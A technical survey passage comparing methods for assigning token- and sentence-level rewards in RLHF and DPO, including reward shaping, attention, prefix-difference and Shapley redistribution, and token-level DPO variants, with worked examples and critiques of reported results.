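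Token-level rewards can fit the preference data well and lead to higher win rates even when they are assigned to the wrong tokens. Preferences between whole responses do not determine whether a reward belongs to "Paris" or to the whole sentence, even with more comparisons.

Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each unfinished response, and set it to 0 for the bare prompt and for finished responses. Then change every token's reward to

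$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The added terms cancel when summed over a response, because each $\Phi(s_{t+1})$ is added at one token and subtracted at the next. Each response therefore keeps the same total and average reward, so the probability of every ranking is unchanged. Each choice of $\Phi$ gives one such reward function.

Suppose the reward network gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1 after "The capital is", and gives the full stop 0.1 in both sentences. Setting $\Phi$ to −0.8 for "The capital is Paris" and to 0 everywhere else lowers the reward for "Paris" to 0.1 and raises the reward for the full stop after it to 0.9. All the rewards are still between 0 and 1. Comparing this sentence with the one about Lyon does not distinguish the two sets of rewards, because the full stops after "Paris" and "Lyon" are different inputs to the network and may have different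 rewards.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that an ordinary reward model trained on complete responses may assign arbitrary rewards to partial ones, because there are more unknown rewards than equations to determine them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that in reinforcement learning generally, several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. How much this matters depends on what the reward is used for.

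When an algorithm credits each token with the sum of all later rewards, changing $r$ to $r'$ shifts that sum by $-\Phi(s_t)$. This term depends only on the text before the token, so it acts as a baseline, and the misplaced credit only adds noise.

Both training rules in Yang and colleagues' method are more vulnerable to this shift, because they use each token's own reward and ignore later ones. With the original rewards, the REINFORCE-style rule favours "Paris" over "Lyon". After the shift, the two cities have the same reward, so the rule no longer favours the correct one and instead credits a full stop that the model would have written anyway. Weighted imitation would similarly emphasize the full stop.

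In practice, which solution the network learns depends on its structure and training. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs to similar inputs, and full stops occur in both good and bad responses, so a high reward is easier to learn for "Paris" than for the full stop. But the network's internal state at the full stop also contains information about the preceding words, so it could still learn the other solution. The aggregation function also affects the result, because token rewards that explain a ranking when averaged may not explain it under a soft maximum.

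*TokenRatio* (2026) makes the related criticism that token-level variants of DPO still fit a preference model for whole responses and differ mainly in how they distribute the signal over the tokens. It instead assumes a preference model for individual tokens and proves that, under this assumption, its training objective leads to the best policy at the token level. The data are still comparisons of whole responses, though, so the additional precision comes from the assumption.

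### Checking the rewards against human labels

Yin and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that their segment rewards contain useful information about credit. When they trained Phi-3 mini with PPO using only the average segment reward for the whole response, it scored 27.15% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the 27.05% it scored with an ordinary reward model. Giving PPO the reward for each segment raised the score to 31.05%, so the gain did not come from a better reward for the whole response. When they took segment rewards from the ordinary reward model's outputs at earlier positions, the score fell to 14.39%, below the model's score before PPO, as one would expect if those outputs are close to arbitrary.

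They also show a few colour-coded examples. In a response about earthquakes that repeats a sentence, the segment model gave the repetitions consistently low rewards, while the token model still gave some of their tokens high rewards. In a text about Buddhism, the token model highlighted parts of words. These examples were chosen and are not a measurement.

Human labels on parts of responses would allow a direct test of token-level rewards learned from overall preferences. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, people mark which sentence is false or which part of a sentence is irrelevant, and the developers train on those marks directly. The test would check whether the low rewards fall on the passages that people marked. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues ran a test of this kind.

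*RED* (2024) divides an existing reward model's score among tokens. No true token rewards exist to compare with, so it used human judgment as a weaker substitute. Twenty people each looked at ten responses and judged whether the token rewards were generally reasonable and highlighted the most important tokens. They accepted the rewards in 97% of cases. Finding a highlighted passage plausible is much easier than choosing the same passage independently, so this result is weak evidence that the rewards are accurate.

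Mathematics allows a stricter test, because people can usually agree on where a solution first goes wrong. ProcessBench is a collection of solutions labeled in this way. According to *FreePRM* (2025), its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with wrong final answers and its accuracy on solutions with correct ones. A model that never reports an error therefore scores 0, however well it does on the correct solutions.

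*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports that a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained on labels for individual steps, reached an average F1 of 75.0 out of 100 on a benchmark for finding errors. A stronger AI model supplied those labels and scored higher on the benchmark. Testing rewards learned from judgements of whole responses on the same benchmark would show how much of this ability they have without step labels.

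The value of more detailed feedback depends on its form. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du et al., 2025) studies learners that receive real feedback on each of $m$ segments, and measures their regret, the reward they lose compared with the best policy. When the feedback is a yes-or-no verdict on each segment, regret falls exponentially as $m$ grows. When it is the sum of the rewards in each segment, more segments reduce regret only slightly. Human preferences resemble the yes-or-no case, where asking people about smaller pieces should help most. Learned segment rewards don't provide that benefit by themselves, because they are derived from the same verdicts on whole responses.

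## Dividing a reward model's score among sentences and tokens

Learning a reward for each segment requires a new reward model. It takes fewer resources to keep an ordinary one, use it to score the complete response, and divide that score among the sentences or tokens. The shares can come from the reward model's internal weights, from its scores for unfinished responses, or from its scores for responses with parts removed.

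### Attention weights

A transformer builds its internal state at each position partly from a weighted average of information about other tokens. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take these attention weights from the reward model's last layer, at the final token, where the model computes the score. They average the weights over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescale them so that the weights $\alpha_t$ of the response's tokens add up to 1. With a score of $r$, the reward for token $t$ is

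$$r_t = b\,\alpha_t\, r + \begin{cases} (1-b)\,r & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $b$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the score to divide. The rewards always add up to $r$. If the score is 0.5, $b$ is 1 and "Paris" has a weight of 0.6, "Paris" gets 0.3. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so the method costs almost nothing.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the whole score, and a false sentence in a good response still gets a positive reward. The sign is also partly arbitrary. Adding 1 to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change the preferences it predicts, but it raises a response's score from −0.5 to 0.5, which turns every penalty in that response into a bonus.

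Chan and colleagues compared their attention-based method with ordinary PPO and with a uniform split, which gives each token the same share. When GPT-2 wrote film reviews and was rewarded for positive sentiment, the average reward during training was 8.32 with attention shares, 7.21 with PPO and 6.60 with the uniform split. For a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model, the averages were 6.55, 5.78 and 6.44, in the same order. A uniform split contains no information about which tokens mattered, so most of the gain over PPO in dialogue came from giving the reward earlier. An AI judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the PPO model 69% of the time, but that comparison did not include the uniform split.

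### Differences between prefix scores

Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *R3HF*, reward each token for the change in score when it joins the text:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

A reward model produces a number at every position, so one pass through the response gives all the prefix scores at little extra cost.

Suppose a three-sentence answer scores 0.2 after its first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.5 when complete. If the prompt alone scores 0, the sentences get 0.2, 0.5 and −0.2, which add up to 0.5. If the prompt alone scores 0.1, the first sentence's share falls to 0.1 and the total to 0.4. The total is always the final score minus the prompt's score. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it doesn't affect which response is best.

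At $\lambda = 1$, PPO credits a token with its own reward and all later ones, so the second sentence gets $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, the final score minus the score before that sentence. The prefix score acts as a baseline, like PPO's value function. A value function that starts from the reward model's parameters gives the same differences at the start of training, but it then learns from the policy's results, while the prefix scores stay fixed.

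These scores are doubtful because a reward model trained only on complete answers can give arbitrary scores to partial ones. The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 might mean that the second sentence is good, or only that the answer no longer looks cut off.

Researchers have proposed several ways to train a reward model on partial responses, mainly for choosing tokens during generation:

- *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* compares prefixes of the two responses in a preference pair, and each prefix inherits the label of its complete response. The opening of a rejected answer then counts as worse even if the mistake comes at the end.
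- *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains on prefixes, but removes the examples that violate consistency between partial and complete scores.
- *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) gives a prefix the score of its best possible completion. "The capital is" then scores as well as "The capital is Paris.", so adding "Paris" earns nothing and adding "Lyon" brings a penalty.

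Prefix differences can still work without these repairs. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* presents the same formula under the name RED. GPT-4 compared each trained version of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with the SFT model on general questions. The RED version won 59.5% of comparisons and lost 20.5%, while the PPO version won 33.5% and lost 31.5%. With Llama 3, RED won more often than PPO (44.5% against 38.0%) but also lost more often (31.5% against 25.5%), so their margins of wins over losses were nearly equal.

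Twenty people also each picked the best answers to ten questions, choosing RED's 42.0% of the time and PPO's 23.5%. RED's advantage may come partly from faster training, because its model moved much further from its reference policy early on. The Llama 3 reward scores don't help to judge this, because the paper prints the same five numbers for question answering and summarization, which must be a copying error.

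### Shapley values

A prefix difference measures what a sentence adds to the sentences before it. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages what it adds over every possible order. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, treat the $N$ passages of a response as players. They let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score when only the passages in the set $S$ are present, with blanks in place of the others and $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Passage $i$ then receives

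$$\mathrm{SV}_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Take the same three-sentence answer. Suppose the sentences score 0.2, 0.4 and 0 by themselves, the first and second together score 0.7, the first and third 0.1, and the second and third 0.3. The six orders give these contributions:

| Order of adding sentences | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence |
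| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The top row contains the prefix differences. Every row adds up to 0.5, so the averages do too. A harmful passage can get a negative share.

The exact calculation needs a score for every subset, which means 8 scores for three sentences but about $9 \times 10^{15}$ for a 53-token summary. Cao and colleagues approximate it with the Owen value, which groups passages and treats distant groups as single blocks, so the number of scores grows with the square of $N$. For a 1-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training steps still took 48 GPU hours when the players were tokens, compared with 7 when they were phrases. The rewards were similar, though the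 researchers had the resources for only one run of each.

The blanks cause the same problem as prefixes, and it is probably worse here, because text with blanks is even less like the answers in the training data. Cao and colleagues say that, ideally, the policy would fill in the blanks many times and the method would average the scores. They add that the method doesn't suit checkers that assess only a final answer.

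On Reddit summaries, the average reward was 4.35 with Shapley shares, 2.85 with attention shares and 1.60 with ordinary PPO. If the reward model were accurate, the Shapley model's lead of 2.75 over PPO would mean that it wins about 94% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the Shapley model's summaries only 61.2% of the time, so most of the extra reward probably didn't reflect better summaries. In dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the Shapley model to the PPO model 56.3% of the time and to the attention model 54.9% of the time.

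### When the best policy stays the same

Although dividing a score could change what the model learns to write, the shift described in the previous section preserves both the best policy and the predicted preferences. It adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, where $\Phi$ must be zero for finished responses. This method is called potential-based reward shaping, and a 1999 theorem established that it preserves the best policy. With a discount $\gamma$ on later rewards, the first term becomes $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$. Prefix differences have this form, with the prefix score as $\Phi$ and $\gamma = 1$, so in principle even an arbitrary prefix score leaves the best policy unchanged.

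Attention shares don't quite fit, because they depend on how the response ends. Chan and colleagues' proof sets $\Phi$ to the final score times the attention weight so far. A partial response determines that number only if the policy always continues it the same way. Cao and colleagues use a different argument for Shapley shares. If the rewards in every response add up to its original score, each policy's expected total is unchanged, so the best policy is too.

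That argument is correct about the total, but PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onward. Leaving out earlier rewards is harmless if they are already fixed, but here they depend on later tokens. Suppose the second token of a two-token answer alone decides whether the score is 1 or 0. A uniform split assigns half of the score to the first token, so PPO credits the second token with only the other half but still applies its full KL penalty. Attention and Shapley shares can cause the same problem when an earlier token's share includes part of a later token's effect.

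Some changes to the reward alter the objective. Using the prefix scores as rewards would give a total of $0.2 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.4$ to an answer that scores 0.5, and the policy could raise its total by writing more sentences. Adding attention shares to the original score, as in Chan and colleagues' first formula, doubles the total, which has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. In practice, they avoid this by mixing the two rewards with $b$. Discounting also changes the objective if the shares don't account for it, because it makes a reward early in the response count for more than the same reward at the end.

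### Grouping tokens into larger actions

In *MA-RLHF*, Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) leave the score at the end of the response but reduce the number of decisions by grouping neighbouring tokens into macro actions, each with one value prediction and one advantage. The model still generates one token at a time, and a group's importance ratio uses the product of its tokens' probabilities. The method doesn't change the total reward or add computation.

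The highest rewards came from the simplest rule, which starts a new group every $n$ tokens, and from a variant that picks group lengths at random. The researchers also tried grouping tokens by grammatical phrase and by a rule based on how predictable the tokens are. With $n = 1$ the method is ordinary PPO, and with unlimited $n$ the whole response is one action.

Grouping tokens helps the final reward reach the beginning of a response. Groups of five reduce a 53-token summary to 11 steps. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this raises the last step's weight in the first token's advantage from 7% to about 60%. A higher $\lambda$ would have a similar effect, so the gains may not come from groups being better units of language than single tokens.

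On Reddit summaries, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model needed 1,700 updates to reach the reward that PPO reached after 3,700. People preferred its summaries to PPO's 74% of the time, and those of a 7-billion-parameter model 69% of the time. In dialogue, the rates were 52% and 56%, which could be due to chance because each test had only 50 examples. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.48% of programming problems on its first try, up from 6.98%.

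The best group size depended on the task and the judge. The reward model gave its highest scores to whole-response actions in summarization and to groups of ten in dialogue. In GPT-4's ratings of summaries, groups of five had the best balance of qualities.

### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing the reward model's score too finely can make training worse. People's judgements, such as whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, concern sentences. The score is a noisy estimate of those judgements, so dividing it among tokens can reward or penalise individual words because of noise.

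A rough calculation shows how this could happen with prefix differences. Suppose each score has an independent error of about 0.05, so the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.07. If an answer scores 0.5, the average share is 0.17 when divided among three sentences, more than twice the error, but 0.008 when divided among 60 tokens, less than an eighth of the error. In practice, neighbouring prefixes probably have similar errors, which partly cancel. Attention shares are less affected because they only multiply the score by a fraction.

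S2T-RLHF first divides the score among sentences. It deletes one word at a time from a sentence, up to three times, and rescores the response, so the reward model always scores a nearly complete answer. A regression relates each change in score to the change in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This gives an influence vector $v_i$, the direction of change in the embedding to which the score is sensitive.

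The sentences then "bargain" over the score. The method looks for positive coefficients $\beta_i$ that satisfy

$$u_i = v_i \cdot \sum_j \beta_j v_j, \qquad u_i \beta_i = 1$$

and gives sentence $i$ the fraction $\omega_i = u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of the score. If two sentences have unrelated influence vectors of lengths 2 and 1, the solution is $u = (2, 1)$, and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.2. The direction of the effect drops out in this case. If deleting words from the first sentence raised the score instead of lowering it, its vector would reverse but its share would still be 0.4. A sentence can therefore earn a large positive share by being harmful.

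For the second step, a small network trained alongside the policy divides each sentence's fraction among its tokens, which gives every token a weight $w_t$. The software does not turn these weights into separate rewards. It uses them to adjust the advantage $A$ of the whole response:

$$A_t = A\left[(1-\kappa) + \kappa\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight, $\kappa$ controls the strength of the adjustment, and clipping limits extreme values. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and clipping between 0.5 and 2, each token's advantage would be between 0.75 and 1.5 times the response's advantage. Every token's advantage has the same sign as the response's, so training still makes a bad sentence in a successful response more probable.

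The theorems about equal totals don't cover this adjustment, because it changes the advantages after PPO has computed them. If two words have advantages of 0.3 and 0.1 and multipliers of 0.75 and 1.5, the gap between their advantages shrinks from 0.2 to 0.075. A larger difference between the multipliers could make the second word's advantage the larger one.

### Does the evidence favour sentences?

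Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the S2T model won more often than it lost against each alternative, losing 36.5% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, 38.0% with attention shares and 43.1% with Shapley shares. With a larger reward model as judge, its lead over Shapley shares narrowed to 45.8% wins and 44.1% losses. It lost to Shapley shares on a set of adversarial prompts and to attention shares on two toxicity datasets.

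Tests of the separate parts bear more directly on how fine the credit should be. Instability here is the average change in PPO's objective between checkpoints during the first 1,000 steps, and the win and loss rates are against ordinary PPO:

| Sentence shares | Token shares | Instability | Wins | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Learned | 0.0062 | 51.4% | 38.8% |
| Bargained | Equal | 0.0013 | 48.5% | 39.1% |
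| Bargained | Learned | 0.0010 | 53.3% | 38.3% |

Bargained sentence shares seemed to make training steadier, as the theory predicts, but learned token shares raised the win rate more. Even with equal sentence shares, training with token credit was steadier than ordinary PPO, which had an instability of 0.0113. The stability figures are weak evidence because they come from only three runs, and their standard deviations, which range from 0.013 to 0.034, are larger than any of the averages.

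The clearest support for the noise argument is one training run at a higher learning rate, $10^{-5}$. The rewards of the models trained with attention and Shapley shares fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while the S2T model's rewards stayed fairly stable. But Cao and colleagues used a still higher rate, $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$, on the same kind of dialogue data with a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, and their Shapley method beat PPO. The collapse seems to depend on the model and the other settings as well as the size of the units.

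Results for attention shares vary just as much. The method did well in the dialogue experiment by Chan and colleagues. In the LLaMA experiment on general questions in *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, however, the attention model had an average reward of −0.43, against 1.46 for PPO and 3.48 for RED. The experiments also used texts of different lengths. The film reviews in *SCAR* had 16 to 24 tokens and the summaries at most 53, while dialogue answers could reach 256, which allowed more noise. The judges ranged from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini to the reward models themselves, which can give the highest score to whichever method best exploits their errors.

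The evidence for dividing the score is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of unit. With Shapley shares, phrases did about as well as tokens and took a seventh of the computation. Learned segment rewards did better than learned token rewards. Reducing computation is a practical reason to prefer larger units. On one GPU, Chen and colleagues measured 11.7 seconds per training step for PPO, 13.2 with attention shares, 21.2 with S2T and 27.0 with Shapley shares. Rescoring the altered sentences accounted for most of S2T's extra time.

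### Asking people to mark the faults

Dividing an existing score among sentences or tokens adds no information about what people prefer, but having people mark faulty passages does. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* uses such marks and argues that raters find it hard to compare long responses that contain several kinds of problem. If one answer has a false date and the other wanders off the topic, the rater must weigh the two faults against each other, and the comparison records only the winner. Marks record where both faults are and what kind they are, so a reward model can learn to penalize the false date even in an otherwise better answer.

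Cao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that rewards based on marked passages lead to better models than rewards for whole responses. The drawback is that someone has to find and classify the faults in each response, whereas the automatic methods can divide the score of any new response without further human work.

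## Reading per-token rewards from the model's own probabilities

A model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) already provides a number for every token, without extra labels or a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the response's probability to its probability under the reference policy. Both log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum as well:

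$$\hat r(x, y) = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response tokens before position $t$. Splitting the reward this way doesn't guarantee that each term gives its token the right credit. Rafailov and colleagues worked out in *From r to Q* what the terms mean when the policy is optimal.

### What a token's log-ratio measures

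Suppose every token has a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which may be zero until the last token, and the policy pays the usual KL penalty. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total of later rewards, minus later penalties, that any policy can reach from the text $s$. It is zero for a finished response. The value of choosing a particular token is then

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

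and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

This is the softmax, the function that turns a language model's raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. The logits of any language model, multiplied by $\beta$, are therefore the Q-values for some reward. Researchers call this Q-function "soft" because the policy spreads its probability over many tokens instead of always taking the best one.

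Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and substituting the formula for $Q^*$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

A token's log-ratio is its reward plus the change in future value, which is potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. Summing the log-ratios over a response cancels every value except $V^*$ of the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so the token-level derivation leads to the ordinary DPO loss.

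Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "Lyon" at the final full stop. The reference policy answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20% of the time, however it words the sentence. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value before the city's name is $0.5 \ln(0.8\,e^{2} + 0.2) = 0.905$. The wrong answer then has these log-ratios:

| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Change in value | $\beta$ × log-ratio |
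| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| capital | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.033 | −0.905 | −0.905 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

In the incorrect sentence, the wrong word gets the entire penalty. In the correct sentence, "Paris" gets 0.095. The full stop gets 0, even though the checker gives its reward there, because the value is already 1 after "Paris" and drops to 0 when the reward arrives. The totals of the two sentences differ by exactly 1, as they should.

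Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level position" to "management position". The log-ratios identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. This example is encouraging, but they did not measure how often the log-ratios identify an error.

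They also tested a prediction about search. Because the values cancel, finding the response with the highest reward, net of the KL penalty, is the same as finding the most probable response under the optimal policy. Beam search does this approximately by keeping the few most probable partial responses at each step. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's preferred ones 10 to 15% more often when the search used five beams than when it used one. Using more than five beams produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, which the researchers interpret as over-optimization of the learned reward. Running the same search on the SFT model would help separate the effect of the learned reward from that of searching.

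A token can have a negative log-ratio without being bad. For tokens drawn from the reference policy, the average log-ratio is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policies differ. If developers first run SFT on the preferred responses, as they often do, DPO should therefore make those responses less probable on average.

### Giving the log-ratios to PPO

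Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, turned the log-ratios into training rewards. Their method, reinforced token optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ and then starts PPO from the SFT model with the reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} \beta_3\, r_\phi(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

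The last term is an ordinary reward model's score for the response. Zhong and colleagues include it to prevent extremely long or short responses. It is also needed because, without it, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times (\pi_{\text{dpo}} / \pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta_1/\beta_2}$. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, that policy is the DPO model itself, and PPO would only reproduce it.

They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. To test how finely to divide the reward, they also moved RTO's token rewards to the end of each sentence or to the end of the response:

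| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard, style-adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 17.40% | 13.2% |
| SimPO | 25.46% | 14.5% |
| PPO | 19.47% | 16.2% |
| RTO, rewards at the end of the response | 21.09% | 13.1% |
| RTO, rewards at the end of each sentence | 23.77% | 19.0% |
| RTO, rewards at each token | 27.00% | 20.3% |
| PPO with the log-ratios as shaping only | 27.52% | 19.2% |

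The rows for RTO are a better test of reward granularity than the comparison with PPO, because the PPO baseline used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO used one with 1 billion. Giving rewards earlier clearly helped, although most of the gain on Arena-Hard came from moving to sentence-level rewards.

For the last row, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the DPO model's total reward at the final token. The response's total reward then equalled the small reward model's score, and the log-ratios affected only when the reward arrived. The results were about as good as RTO's, so the DPO model was useful mainly for dividing credit among tokens, while the explicit reward model could score the response. RTO also matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data.

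### Adding constraints or weights to DPO

Other methods keep DPO's offline training and change its loss. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), or TDPO, controls the KL divergence at every token in order to preserve varied output. It scores a token by its advantage over the reference policy's average choice, which adds a term to the log-ratio:

$$A(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

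This divergence grows quickly when the trained policy stops using tokens that the reference policy often uses. In the basic loss, which compares the two responses' total advantages, drift from the reference policy along the rejected response increases the loss.

The benefit over DPO is uncertain. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, TDPO scored 20.13% on AlpacaEval 2, nearly 3 points above DPO, but the two were equal on Arena-Hard. *TGDPO* (2025) found very little difference between the two methods. Its own method uses token rewards from an already trained model in a new DPO run, and the results depended heavily on which model was used. In one setting, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 12.8% with rewards from a DPO model and 26.9% with rewards from a SimPO model.

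*TIS-DPO* (2024) instead gives each token a weight in the DPO loss. Two contrasting models supply it, $\pi^+$, which favours high-reward tokens, and $\pi^-$, which favours low-reward ones:

$$w_t = k \exp\left(\mu\, \mathrm{clamp}\left(\log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid s_t)},\, L,\, U\right)\right)$$

If $\pi^+$ gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.3, then with $k = \mu = 1$ the token's weight is 3, unless the upper limit $U$ is lower than $\ln 3$. The limits stop a few extreme ratios from dominating training. Developers can get the two models by running DPO once normally and once with the labels reversed, but this makes the method slow. In a test in *TokenRatio*, it took 5 hours 40 minutes, compared with 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO.

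### A preference at every position

TBPO (token-level Bregman preference optimization), the method in *TokenRatio*, changes the preference model itself. Instead of one comparison between responses, it assumes a comparison at each position $t$ between the next token of the preferred response and the next token of the rejected one:

$$P(y_t^w \text{ beats } y_t^l) = \sigma\big(S(s_t^w, y_t^w) - S(s_t^l, y_t^l)\big)$$

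The score $S$ can be the expected reward if the model writes this token and the reference policy finishes the response. For the policy that best trades off this score against a KL penalty at each token,

$$S(s, a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

where $Z(s)$ is the average of $e^{S/\beta}$ over the reference policy's next tokens. In DPO the normalizer cancels, since both responses follow the same prompt. In TBPO the two tokens usually follow different text, so the normalizers have to stay in the comparison.

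For example, the full stops in "The capital is Paris." and "The capital is Lyon." have expected rewards of 1 and 0, so the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning. Without the correction, training would have to fit this difference by making a full stop more likely after "Paris" and less likely after "Lyon". With the correction, $\beta \log Z$ is 1 for the "Paris" prefix and 0 for the "Lyon" prefix. This accounts for the entire difference, so the probabilities of the full stops can stay as they are.

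Computing $Z$ exactly is impractical. TBPO-Q trains a small network on the language model's last layer to predict $\log Z$. TBPO-A uses the advantage as its score, as TDPO does, so the correction becomes a difference between two KL divergences. The software estimates these from the probabilities it already has. With the settings in the experiments, the loss for a pair works out as

$$\frac{1}{4T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(e^{-g_t} - g_t - 1\big)$$

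where $g_t$ is the corrected gap between the two scores and $T$ is the length of the shorter response. DPO's push on a pair fades to zero as the gap grows, but this loss keeps pushing at half its initial strength or more.

The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 55.59 | 63.82 |
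| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO without the correction | not tested | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

About half of TBPO's gain over DPO in the Llama model depends on the correction. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, two AI judges gave TBPO-Q win rates of 73% and 77% against DPO. TBPO's responses were shorter than DPO's in dialogue, so length does not explain its success there. Training took about 40 to 55% longer than with DPO.

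### Does every token of the better response win?

TBPO's basic assumption is hard to accept literally, because the loss compares the two answers position by position. If the preferred answer is "Paris is the capital." and the rejected one is "The capital is Lyon.", the loss compares "Paris" with "The" and "is" with "capital", though the words in each pair are not alternatives to each other. An extra word near the beginning of one answer shifts every later comparison.

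The probabilities are also hard to reconcile with a labeler's judgment, which always favors one response or the other. *TokenRatio* defines the probability that one response beats another as the product of the token-level probabilities. If the better response wins each position with probability 0.9, it wins all ten positions of a ten-token response only 35% of the time, and loses all ten about once in ten billion tries. In the other 65% of cases, each response wins some positions, which corresponds to neither choice the labeler can make.

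TBPO treats the opening of the preferred answer as better than the opening of the rejected one, even when the preferred answer begins badly. It also ignores tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. If a rejected answer has 200 tokens and its only mistake is at token 150, comparing it with a 100-token answer misses the mistake.

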